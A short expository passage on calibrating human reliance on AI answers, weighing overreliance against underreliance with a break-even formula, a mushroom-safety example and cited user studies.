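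A loss of accuracy may also be acceptable if overreliance does more harm than underreliance. If accepting a wrong answer is *h* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the display breaks even at *p* = *hW*/(*hW* + *C*). To make the display worthwhile, *h* must be more than about 1.6 in the example with equal drops of 25 points, about 1.5 at the rates in Lu and colleagues' first experiment, and 9 with equal drops on answers that are right 90% of the time.

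But trusting a model too little can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. A person who accepts a wrong "yes" and a person who rejects a right "no" both eat a poisonous mushroom. A display that appeared only with "yes" answers could prevent poisonings but lead people to throw away some safe mushrooms. One that also cast doubt on "no" answers could cause some poisonings. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, describes both excessive trust in AI second opinions and a tendency to cling to one's own first judgement.

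Designers can't count on users to make this adjustment when more is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people in the high-stakes condition tended to follow wrong AI advice more often than those in the low-stakes condition. People who took longer to decide rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice.
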